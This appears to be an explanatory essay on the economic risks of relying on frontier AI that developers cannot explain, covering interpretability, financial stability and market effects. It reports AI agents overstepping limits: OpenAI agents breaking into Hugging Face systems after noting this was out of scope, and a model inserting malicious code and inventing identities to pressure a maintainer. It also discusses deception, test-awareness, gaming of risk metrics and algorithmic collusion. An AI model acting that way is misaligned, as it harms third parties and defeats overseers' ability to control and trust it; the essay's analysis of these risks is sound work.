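# Economic reliance on AI systems their developers cannot fully explain

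## What it means to rely on AI that its makers cannot explain

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software that lets it act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make some of the best known. People in finance, healthcare, education and software use these systems to read documents, write code and answer customers, and a growing share of economic activity depends on them. The companies that build them know how they trained a model and can measure what it does, but they usually cannot explain why it produced a particular output. A system is called opaque when nobody can explain its inner workings in a way people can use, even if anyone can read every number in it.

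Economists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about how dangerous it is to rely on AI that its makers cannot explain. Part of the disagreement arises because "understanding" and "reliance" can each mean several things.

### How training produces numbers that nobody wrote

In ordinary software, a person writes each rule. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. A large language model is built differently. Engineers write the code for a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers, each passing its results to the next. Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. These weights start out random.

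Then comes pre-training. The training program takes a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The program compares this guess with the word that really came next and computes an error, known as the loss. Calculus shows, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for the full list of weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step, the rule is:

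θ (new) = θ (old) − η × ∇L(θ (old))

The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the minus sign means the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers repeat this step over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the second stage, they train the model further on chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem. Finally, they connect the model to tools, filters and other software.

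Training an AI model produces a file of billions or trillions of weights, and no person chose any of them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe training with four items (the network's architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule) and point out that none is hidden from the people who run it. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that it designs the rules of training and that the specific behaviours emerge from them.

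Trained models are hard to understand because the loss depends only on the model's output, so nothing in the training procedure pushes the weights towards an arrangement that a person could follow. Amodei reports that most single neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated words and concepts, because a network that overlaps its concepts can hold more of them than it has neurons. An engineer who wants to inspect the part of the model that deals with loan repayments, for example, has no obvious place to look.

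### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose a bank asks a model to summarise a company's annual report before making a loan. The summary reads well and is mostly right, but it leaves out a note warning that the company may soon have to repay a large debt early. How much of this could the model's developer understand?

The developer knows something about the principles of training. Scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment, predict how the average loss falls as data and computing power grow. Engineers can also tune a setting such as the step size on small, cheap models and carry it over to a large one. But this knowledge is patchy. Simon and colleagues expect a full theory to arrive, yet they call present understanding "primitive" and say that practitioners found their training methods largely by trial and error. Existing theory also mostly describes averages, so a law that predicts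 the loss over a whole body of text does not help explain one missing note.

To explain the omission, the developer would need to know the internal mechanism, meaning the chain of calculations that led from the words of the note to their absence from the summary. Researchers can give such an explanation for very simple tasks. OpenAI trained small models with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero, then studied how one of them finishes quoted text in the programming language Python, where the closing quote mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. The researchers found a handful of components that record which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. This small circuit still did the job when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they cut the circuit's few connections.

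Developers often cannot fully explain how a frontier model produced a lending summary. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) says that engineers can record a network's inputs, intermediate values and outputs, but often cannot use those records to explain faithfully what caused a complex decision.

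A developer that cannot explain its model may still know a lot about how the model behaves in tests. It could run the model on 10,000 annual reports whose important notes experts have already marked, and count how many summaries leave one out. A bank could make good use of that figure without knowing how the model works, but the figure may not hold for the bank's own documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in real use. In one study it cites, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the unadjusted versions, so a buyer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the change. The report also notes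 that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

Finally, the effects on society depend on facts outside the model. The consequences of the missing note depend on whether loan officers still read the full report, how many other banks use the same model, and whether companies learn to write reports that it summarises favourably. A developer who could explain every weight might still know none of this. Economists do not have the answers yet either. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a public statement by economists in which one of the organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, said that AI capabilities were advancing far faster than "our understanding of the economic implications".

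The common claim that developers "do not understand" their models is therefore largely true of the internal mechanism but only partly true of the other three. Much of the argument over safety is about whether good test results can make up for the lack of an explanation of the mechanism.

### Opacity that disclosure can cure, and opacity that it cannot

The bank knows less than the developer. If the model is closed, the bank sends in text, gets text back and sees nothing in between. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an early and influential paper, separated three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine-learning algorithms at the scale people use them. A company can end secrecy by publishing, and a customer can hire skilled staff, but neither step removes the opacity that comes from the algorithms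 themselves.

Models whose weights anyone can download show the difference between disclosing a model and explaining it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency in language models, contrasts them with closed models, whose internal components outsiders cannot access. But the *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025) found that the developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and LLaMA often withhold the training data and much of the training method. Outsiders can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing fully how they were produced. The developer has this information but still lacks an explanation of how the model works. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly observed of older systems that a person whose credit application fails often cannot find out how the system reached that output, and that the expert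 typically does not know which pattern in the data the system used.

Simon and colleagues say that the central challenge is complexity, not opacity, because researchers can record every weight and every intermediate value. They use "opacity" to mean hidden information, so their claim does not really conflict with the usage here.

Size is one part of the complexity. Reading a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, call this opacity in practice, and distinguish it from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand the system. They judge that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Their "in principle" is weaker than it sounds, because it includes cases where the relevant mathematics is not yet known.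 OpenAI's quote-mark circuit shows that some learned mechanisms can be explained, but it doesn't show whether, or how soon, a frontier model could be explained too.

The bank can ask the model why it left the note out, and the answer may well help the bank find the error. But Brunnermeier points out that such an explanation is another output of the model. It is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the summary, so someone has to test whether it is accurate.

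### Needing the system and having money in it

"Reliance" also covers two different things. Operational reliance means that work would stop, slow or worsen if an AI system became unavailable or faulty. Financial exposure is the loss that investors, lenders and economies would bear if AI companies or AI investments lost value.

An insurer may use a frontier model to read its claims without owning shares in any AI company. If the provider shuts the model down for a week, claims pile up, but if the provider's share price halves and the service keeps running, the insurer's claims work is unaffected. For a pension fund that has put a tenth of its money into AI companies, and whose staff work with spreadsheets, a fall in the shares would reduce members' savings even though a week's shutdown would not disrupt its daily work.

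Brunnermeier proposes stress tests for the financial system with separate scenarios for operations and asset prices. In the first, a widely used model fails, is compromised or suddenly disappears, and supervisors check whether banks can keep their critical functions going. The second concerns repricing, which can happen without any model failing. When the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released cheap models with near-frontier performance, in early 2025 and mid-2026, the new competition led markets to sharply reprice AI-related assets, and investors lost money. A single event can also affect both operations and prices. Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026 after a government order, and Fortune (2026) reported that investors had to ask whether the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion allowed for such a risk.

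Opacity matters most for operational reliance, particularly when a system is faulty rather than unavailable. An outage is easy to notice. But if a model keeps running and omits an important note from one in every few hundred summaries, the fault may go unnoticed for months. Such a fault is harder to predict, and its extent harder to determine, when people don't understand well how the model works.

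### Fallbacks, systemic risk and the question they raise

A failure does less harm if the user has a fallback, meaning another way of doing the work, by people or by a different system, that can be put to use in time. Brunnermeier gives the example of cash. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash still worked, and several central banks maintain emergency cash capacity for such cases. Having the fallback ready in time is the hard part. An insurer that let its claims readers go two years ago can hire and train new ones, but not within a few days.

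A fallback also has to suit the kind of failure. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), which compares closed models with fully transparent ones, observes that nobody can take a published model away from a user who has the computing power to run it. A downloaded copy therefore protects the insurer against a provider withdrawing its service, but not against a fault in the model's weights, because the copy has the same weights.

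Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads or repeats until it damages a whole system, such as finance or healthcare. An insurer that falls behind with its claims mainly harms its own customers. The failure would spread if hospitals ran short of money because the insurer had stopped paying them, and it would repeat if a hundred insurers used the same model and it misread the same clause. Others use the term more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for any risk that results from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI, including job losses and weaker critical thinking, while the European Union's AI Act applies it to general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm.

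Heavy reliance on AI and poor understanding of it may together create a danger that neither creates alone. If nobody uses a poorly understood model, its failure disrupts nobody's work. Modern economies depend completely on electricity, and grid failures are expensive, but engineers know how a grid works and can usually trace a fault and say where else it might occur. An economy could also come to depend on a frontier model whose faults nobody can trace.

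Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how systems so central to the economy work. Brunnermeier is more concerned with what he calls asymmetric understanding, in which AI agents can predict people but people cannot reliably predict the agents. Others hold that societies can rely safely on what they cannot explain. Wood and Rebera, for example, argue that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have sound judgment and know the necessary minimum about what it does.

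## The view that this reliance is a new kind of danger

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei writes that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers total ignorance of how such systems work unacceptable because he expects them to be central to the economy, technology and national security, and to act with a great deal of autonomy.

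He also calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is open to doubt, since doctors prescribed some medicines for decades before anyone knew how they worked. But the case for danger does not depend on this claim, because even a familiar lack of understanding could cause new harm if much more of the economy relied on technology that no one could fully explain.

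Amodei traces several risks to opacity. Researchers worry that training could produce a model that deceives people, and such a model's answers would be poor evidence of its honesty. He compares questioning it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them. Opacity also makes the danger of deception hard to establish. Amodei concedes that nobody had solid real-world evidence of models deceiving people to gain power, and he sympathises with readers who find the theoretical arguments unconvincing. He thinks looking inside the models is the most likely way to get such evidence.

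Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internal workings that would have a high chance of revealing its faults, including any tendency to lie. The scan would be useful because it is independent of training. If a developer trained a model until its scans looked clean, the model might keep its faults and only stop showing them on the scan, so Amodei advises companies to treat the scan like a hidden exam and use it sparingly.

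He proposes three remedies. Companies, universities and independent researchers should work more on interpretability. Governments should make AI companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, though he thinks the field is too young for a law requiring companies to scan their models. Democracies should also restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which might give democracies a lead of a year or two. They could use part of that time to understand their models before building stronger ones. By 2027, Anthropic aims to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems".

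That target is more ambitious than his forecast in the same essay, where he bets that a reliable scan will exist within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By his dates, the economy could depend on extremely capable systems for three to nine years before anyone can inspect them properly. His remedies would speed up understanding or allow more time for it, but none limits how far people rely on the models in the meantime.

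The worry has since spread beyond one essay. In September 2026, *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reported that every leading AI company now has a team assigned to find out what its own models are doing (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The column quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and wrote that audits of models' alignment were "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques. This suggests that the 2027 target was still some way off.

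### The argument in four premises

Amodei does not lay out his case step by step. With some help from other writers who share his concern, it comes to this:

1. Developers cannot predict how a frontier model will behave from its internal mechanism.
2. They therefore cannot rule out rare or hidden faults.
3. The more people rely on a model, the more a fault costs them, and the more it costs them to stop using the model.
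4. Reliance is growing faster than understanding.

If all four are true, the harm to expect from a fault grows over time, and so does the price of escaping it.

An experiment could test whether developers can predict a model's behaviour from its mechanism. One team would get the model's weights and the tools to inspect them, while another could only run the model. Both would then forecast its behaviour on tasks neither had tried. If the inspectors did clearly better, especially on rare failures, that would cast serious doubt on the first premise. Anthropic has run a related exercise. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several others, some using interpretability tools, found it. This shows that inspection can help, but the exercise did not measure how often inspection would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

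Developers can test for faults in a model they cannot fully explain, but tests can miss rare ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 realistic tests and sees no serious error. Standard statistics then gives 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers use the model a million times a day, there could still be about 300 serious errors daily, and the estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Amodei said that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people", and that developers cannot formally verify them as they can verify code. He compared the problem to guaranteeing that a particular person could never behave badly.

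The comparison also helps his opponents, since employers rely every day on people for whom nobody could give such a guarantee. "Cannot rule out" proves little, because engineers cannot rule out every rare fault in an aircraft either. The argument needs the stronger claim that developers cannot show faults to be rare enough for the work people give the model. Long incident records could refute that claim. If serious faults in service stayed as rare as tests had predicted, across many uses and several generations of models, good testing would have made up for the missing explanation.

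In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. According to VandeHei and Allen, one agent noted in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope and continued anyway. There was so much evidence that the outside investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. But Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics who studies financial crises, points out in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The incident is good evidence that a developer can fail to foresee what its models will do, but weaker evidence about the filtered products that businesses buy.

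The third premise is that a model's faults and its withdrawal both do more damage when more work depends on it. The part about faults is close to true by definition, so the part about withdrawal is more interesting. Suppose an insurer discovers that its model is misreading a clause, which costs €20,000 a day in wrong payments. If its claims staff are still there, it will switch the model off. If they have left, and a stoppage would cost €100,000 a day, it will keep the faulty model running until someone repairs it. Heavy reliance can thus lead people to tolerate faults they know about. In *AI and financial stability*, a talk to a conference on banking supervision, Danielsson (2025) warned that authorities could not simply turn AI off in the way an exchange suspends trading, because other systems would need it and the shutdown might do more damage. Evidence would undermine this premise if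 it showed that heavy users lose little more than light users when a model fails, because their fallbacks work.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test, because reliance and understanding are not measured in the same unit. One workable test would be to count the important tasks that depend on models whose serious errors nobody can explain, and check whether the number is rising. The premise would be false if interpretability research caught up, or if companies kept such models out of important work.

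### Intellectual debt

People use answers they don't yet understand because the answers are useful straight away. Jonathan Zittrain, a law and technology scholar at Harvard, calls the result "intellectual debt". In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2019) wrote that people take on this debt when they accept a machine's answers without looking for the theory behind them. In a handbook chapter of the same name, Zittrain (2022) gives the example of aspirin, which dates from 1897 but which nobody could explain until 1995.

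He does not think people should refuse to use something that works just because nobody can explain it. Only a pedant, he says, would turn down a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. He worries that machine learning offers unexplained tools in almost every field at once, and that there is less pressure to explain them once they work. An explanation takes time and money, and a company whose model already works may see little reason to pay for one. In a companion article, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, Zittrain (2019) therefore asked readers to worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right", as well as about its mistakes.

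The debt matters because a theory helps people recognize when to stop trusting a method. A lender who knows that a credit score works by detecting steady wages has reason to doubt it when many borrowers start freelancing. For a lender who has only the score, the first sign of trouble may be a rise in defaults.

Zittrain is also concerned about what happens when unexplained systems feed one another. His example is a used biology book that two Amazon sellers offered in 2011 for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for a few days and worked out why. One seller set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059% of the first's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

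0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of nearly 27%. At that rate, a $50 book passes $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Each rule made sense for the seller who used it, and the absurd price came only from the combination.

Neither seller needed machine learning for this, so interaction can cause trouble even when every part is simple. Opacity makes such trouble harder to diagnose. Eisen could work out both rules with a little arithmetic, but he could hardly have done that for two large neural networks. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly, since ten systems form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, not counting larger groups.

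It is also unclear who should investigate faults. A bank is responsible for a bad patch to its own software, but when a fault arises from the interaction of two companies' models, neither company may be responsible. Zittrain proposes a kind of public balance sheet that would record where society depends on unexplained answers, so that researchers could start with the riskiest ones. He also suggests that companies deposit widely used algorithms and data sets where academics could study them. His examples show persuasively how intellectual debt arises, but he does not measure how fast it is growing.

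### Trust earned in calm years

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, describe how a bank or regulator can come to trust AI with harder tasks. It first gives AI simple, repetitive tasks, and people check the advice. The advice turns out right many times, at much lower cost than human work, and the checking comes to seem unnecessary. Managers then hand over harder tasks because AI succeeded at easier ones, although that success is no evidence that it can do the harder ones.

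In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann liken this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. The dangerous job for AI is handling a financial crisis. Crises are rare, and each differs from the ones before. How a crisis unfolds also depends on how politicians, regulators and rival banks react, and since they do not know this until it happens, no data set contains it. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that AI will be least reliable when the decisions matter most, which they call wrong-way risk, a term for exposure that grows as the danger grows.

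By their figures, a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. If each year carries the same independent risk, the chance that a model's first five years in one country pass without a crisis is (42/43)⁵, or about 89%. Most banks that adopt AI will therefore have a clean record from calm years, which may be little evidence of how the model would cope in a crisis.

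Opacity makes the danger worse. If engineers could explain how a model reached its decisions, a bank could ask whether the same reasoning would hold in a crisis. Without that explanation, the bank has to rely on the model's past performance.

Some authorities want to keep AI in a purely advisory role, but Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this can last. Once officials depend on a model for their analysis, they may have no other advice to compare with its output, and that output in effect becomes the decision.

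The argument does not show that people would do better. Its proponents accept that human regulators struggle with crises for many of the same reasons, and an experienced banker may have lived through only one crisis. The argument also rests on theory and analogy, with no data on how trust in AI has grown inside banks. If the banks that relied most on AI did no worse than the others in a crisis, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

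### Whether reliance can be reversed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a society that trusted AI too much may find it very difficult to step back. They think people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces their work and judgement, and that this loss could become "effectively irreversible" without any sudden takeover by machines.

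Part of the difficulty is that human experts need years of training, while companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it and companies have less reason to teach it. The insurer can therefore have fewer claims assessors to fall back on even before the model has replaced anyone, because fewer young people are training for the job. Competition adds to the difficulty, since a company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not.

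The most serious obstacle to reversing course is political. Governments have had to listen to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes, labour and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen. People who wanted to reduce the reliance on AI would then have lost much of the leverage they needed.

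These obstacles differ in strength. An insurer can train new staff in a few years, and competitors can withdraw together if a law requires them all to. Only the political obstacle comes close to justifying the word "irreversible", and it arises only if AI replaces human labour across most of the economy. The loss of skills is enough to support the more modest claim that withdrawal gets more expensive over time.

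Kulveit and colleagues stress that humans could gradually lose influence even if each AI system does what its owner specified, so fully understanding every model would not prevent it. They believe people can still intervene, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out the people who would resist. The feedback loops in *Gradual Disempowerment* all make the problem worse, he observes, whereas new technologies have often provoked conflict and organised opposition. Public attitudes could shift sharply, and a trend could stall or reverse. This is a fair criticism of a forecast that extends current trends, but it shows only that resistance is likely, and resistance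 may fail or come after the skills have been lost. The claim about reversibility would be seriously weakened if companies or governments removed AI from work that had come to depend on it, with tolerable losses, and kept it out while their rivals went on using it.

### Whether opacity slows reliance

Part of Amodei's essay counts against his own argument. He writes that companies do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could do great harm. He adds that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which rules out models that nobody can explain. The lack of understanding would then limit reliance on AI in the settings where it is most dangerous, and the economy would rely on AI mainly where mistakes would do little harm.

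Progress in interpretability would also make it easier to use AI in decisions that have to be explained, such as mortgage lending. Amodei counts this as a benefit, and it is one if the explanations are good. But an explanation that satisfied a lender's lawyers and missed the model's faults would lead the lender to use the model too soon.

One reply is that competition weakens this restraint on the use of AI. Danielsson told the supervisors that promises such as "We would never use AI for X" are usually not credible while AI offers large savings. In his 2026 slides, he adds that firms that avoid AI earn lower profits and their decision-makers earn less. He also says that the departments managing banks' liquidity are already among the largest users of AI in banking. Some reliance also develops without a management decision, as when employees use chatbots without permission. Amodei himself compares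 slowing AI down against market pressure to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe", though he is referring to the development of AI, not its use.

This reply works better against voluntary caution than against legal limits. A bank that holds back by choice loses ground to bolder rivals, which doesn't happen when a rule binds every lender. But rules can change, and Danielsson advises financial authorities to stop demanding that firms trace each AI decision to a specific mechanism, because he considers this impossible. If they took his advice, the legal limits would loosen without anyone understanding the models any better.

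### Amodei's commercial interest

Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the systems he warns about. When the interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations raised the suspicion that the company's talk of safety was marketing, he replied that it had funded interpretability research for about four years while the research had no commercial value, and had published all the results. He also said Anthropic had held back its first model for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

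Amodei's commercial interest does not make his argument wrong. Its premises are claims about models and markets that other people can check, and Zittrain, Danielsson, and Kulveit and colleagues support parts of it with their own arguments. Some of what Amodei admits also goes against that interest, such as that his industry's products are unfit for many high-stakes uses.

The interest matters more for his forecasts and remedies. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a reliable scan is as close as he believes, and he says openly that Anthropic hopes to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that will pay for explanations. Export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the disclosure rules he favours would cover a type of safety policy that he says Anthropic was the first to release. Each proposal may still be right, but it needs support from evidence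 other than his word.

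## The view that AI could come to understand markets better than people understand AI

Amodei worries mainly about faults that developers cannot find. In his paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole meeting, Brunnermeier assumes that AI agents (AI systems that act with delegated authority) are very good at their jobs. He asks what would happen to financial markets and central banks if these agents could predict people but people could not predict them.

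### How a society knows more than its members

The argument starts from how much people rely on knowledge they do not have. A saver cannot check her bank's loans, but she can trust the auditor who examines its accounts, the supervisor who examines its risks and the courts that can punish fraud. Brunnermeier uses the term "societal understanding" for the way trust lets a society understand what no single member understands. He sets two conditions for such trust. Every part of the whole must have at least one person who understands it, and institutions must be able to judge performance, notice when something goes wrong and impose consequences.

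His standard for understanding is less demanding than a full explanation. People understand something, relative to a particular question, if no correct and more detailed account would change their answer by more than a small tolerance, ε. If M is their model of the matter, M′ is any correct refinement of it, and a is the answer each gives when someone takes action i, the condition is

|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

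for every action i that the question covers. By this standard, society already understood aspirin, Zittrain's example of intellectual debt, because the later discovery of its mechanism did not change how doctors prescribed it.

Doctors could trust aspirin based on its results because a drug does not adapt to the people testing it. An AI agent might adapt, so good results in a trial may not predict how it will act later. If nobody can reconstruct a decision the agent made, the auditor knows as little about it as the saver does, and the first condition for trust is not met.

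### Hidden facts and unfamiliar reasoning

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one party to a deal knows something the other does not. Suppose a company asks a bank for a €1 million loan, and its manager knows that its largest customer is about to leave. The bank does not know this, but it knows that customers sometimes leave, so it can estimate the risk and charge for it. A 10% chance of losing half the loan, for example, is an expected loss of €50,000. The bank can also ask to see the customer's contract.

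Asymmetric understanding can exist even when both sides have the same facts. Brunnermeier's main example comes from Go, a board game in which both players see every piece. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake, yet it helped AlphaGo win. More information would not have helped the commentators, because their way of judging positions undervalued the move.

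Under Brunnermeier's definition, one party understands how the other will respond in the situations that matter, while the other's best available model of the first keeps being wrong. A program that behaves erratically does not qualify, because it understands nothing, and neither do two AI traders that cannot understand each other. Brunnermeier thinks AI could qualify because language models learn from a vast record of how people think, and because systems that practise against themselves can find strategies no person has tried. He accepts that people have local, private and unwritten knowledge that the training data may lack.

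The Go match supports one half of the definition better than the other, because the experts clearly misread the program, but a winning move is weak evidence that the program understood Lee Sedol. The experts later worked out the move's logic, which Brunnermeier says ended the asymmetry. In a market, such an explanation would be little help if it came after the trades had been made.

### What opacity and misalignment each contribute

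The asymmetry depends on opacity, because people would stop misreading an agent if they could translate its decision rule into terms they understood. But opacity alone is not enough to sustain it. People can often manage with a rough picture based on results, as they have with aspirin, unless the thing they are watching adapts in ways that make that picture wrong.

Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its designers intended. Brunnermeier describes a trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates. Bond prices rise when rates fall, so holding long-term bonds was profitable, and the system may have learned to hold them rather than to seek good returns for the risk, as its designers wanted. The two goals lead to the same trades until rates rise.

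A system can also meet a target while defeating its purpose. Banks often limit "value-at-risk", the loss a position should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. A position that earns a little on 99.5% of days and loses €100 million on the rest has no measured risk under this test. A system told to raise returns within the limit could find such positions without intending to deceive. An inspector who could read the system's decision rule might spot the problem. Brunnermeier argues that misalignment becomes undetectable under asymmetric understanding.

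He also cites tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The tests ran with internet access and without the provider's cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The tests show that an agent can go beyond its instructions in ways that would matter a great deal at a bank.

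### Why a price could become hard to read

A market price is useful partly because it carries information. If some traders learn that a drug trial has gone well, they buy the drugmaker's shares, the price rises, and people who never heard of the trial can infer good news. Mathematically, the price P is a function f of the traders' private information s, and observers recover s by inverting f, as s = f⁻¹(P).

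Suppose a share normally trades at €100, and private news should change its value by s euros. Traders' orders push a fraction k of that change into the price, so

P = 100 + k × s.

In a simple model, a share starts at €100, and news that changes its value by s euros moves its price by k times s. If observers know from experience that k is 0.5, they can infer from a price of €104 that s is 8 and the share is worth €108. If AI agents do most of the trading and k could be anything from 0.25 to 1, the same price is consistent with news worth anywhere from €4 to €16. If the agents sometimes sell on good news to mislead their rivals, k can be negative, and observers cannot tell from the price whether the news is good.

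This is central to Brunnermeier's argument about markets, and it requires more than AI being opaque. Observers who can estimate k by comparing past prices with what later came out don't need to know how traders think. His answer draws on the Lucas critique, which says that statistical relationships shift when policy changes because people adjust to the new policy. AI agents may adjust faster than people, and a new prompt or retraining can change their behaviour. For the argument to hold, k must keep changing faster than observers can estimate it. This is possible, but he offers no measurements of how quickly AI trading strategies change, and he lists new tests of how well prices reflect information as future work.

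If prices became hard to read, human traders would hesitate to buy during a fall they could not explain. Their buying normally helps to stop a fall, so markets would become more erratic. Some investors would leave or move to venues without AI traders, which would make it harder to buy or sell without moving the price. Investors who track an index would also suffer, because they rely on prices to reflect other people's research.

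### Why a central bank might have to plan for the worst

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate and tells markets how it is likely to respond to events. Traders combine this with their own information and move long-term rates, which affect borrowing and investment. The bank uses these rates to help assess the economy. AI traders can learn the bank's habits from its speeches, minutes and past decisions. The bank has no comparable record of how AI traders decide, and it learns less from prices it cannot interpret.

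Brunnermeier accepts that the central bank and traders mostly want the same thing. When traders predict the bank's actions correctly, they do part of its work for it. The relationship can turn hostile when the bank risks its own balance sheet by defending a fixed exchange rate, capping bond yields or lending in a panic. Traders who know when it will step in can take big risks, keep the gains and leave the bank with the losses. He fears that AI traders could put the bank in this position without it noticing until it had no choice but to pay, much as the experts understood AlphaGo's move too late.

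A bank that cannot predict traders may have to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which economists call a max-min strategy. Suppose it is choosing between two rules for emergency lending, with these costs:

| | Traders behave as expected | Traders exploit the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finely tuned rule | €1 billion | €10 billion |
| Blunt rule | €3 billion | €4 billion |

If the bank can estimate the chance of exploitation at 10%, the finely tuned rule costs €1.9 billion on average and the blunt one €3.1 billion, so it should choose the finely tuned rule. If it cannot estimate the chance and wants to limit the worst case, it should choose the blunt rule, although this costs an extra €2 billion whenever traders behave as expected. Limiting the worst case still requires the bank to know roughly what the traders might do, and Brunnermeier concedes that the method does not apply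 directly if nobody can specify the range of AI behaviour.

### Trading algorithms that learned to collude

The paper is mostly theoretical, but it draws on a market simulation from *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). Two trading programs are each given an asset's end-of-period value, and each chooses one of 15 order sizes. Other simulated investors trade for unrelated reasons, some of them at random. A dealer, called the market maker, sets the price using statistical estimates from the past 10,000 periods. A large order can earn more for the trader who places it, but it moves the price against both. Competing traders therefore place large orders, whereas a cartel would place smaller ones and share a higher total profit.

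The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table with a score, Q, for every order size in every situation, and after each trade it revises one entry:

Q (new) = (1 − α) × Q (old) + α × [profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation]

The researchers set α to 0.01, so each new result has a weight of 1%, and ρ to 0.95, so later profits count for nearly as much as present ones. The programs often choose at random at first, but over time they settle on the orders with the highest scores. Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. They cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

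Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and measured profit on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for a perfect cartel:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little random trading, Δ averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers disturbed the price. After a tiny disturbance, the programs kept trading as before. After a larger one, both traded aggressively in the next period, as if punishing a cheat, and then gradually returned to their earlier behavior. When the researchers hid the previous price, the programs could not learn this response, and Δ fell to zero.

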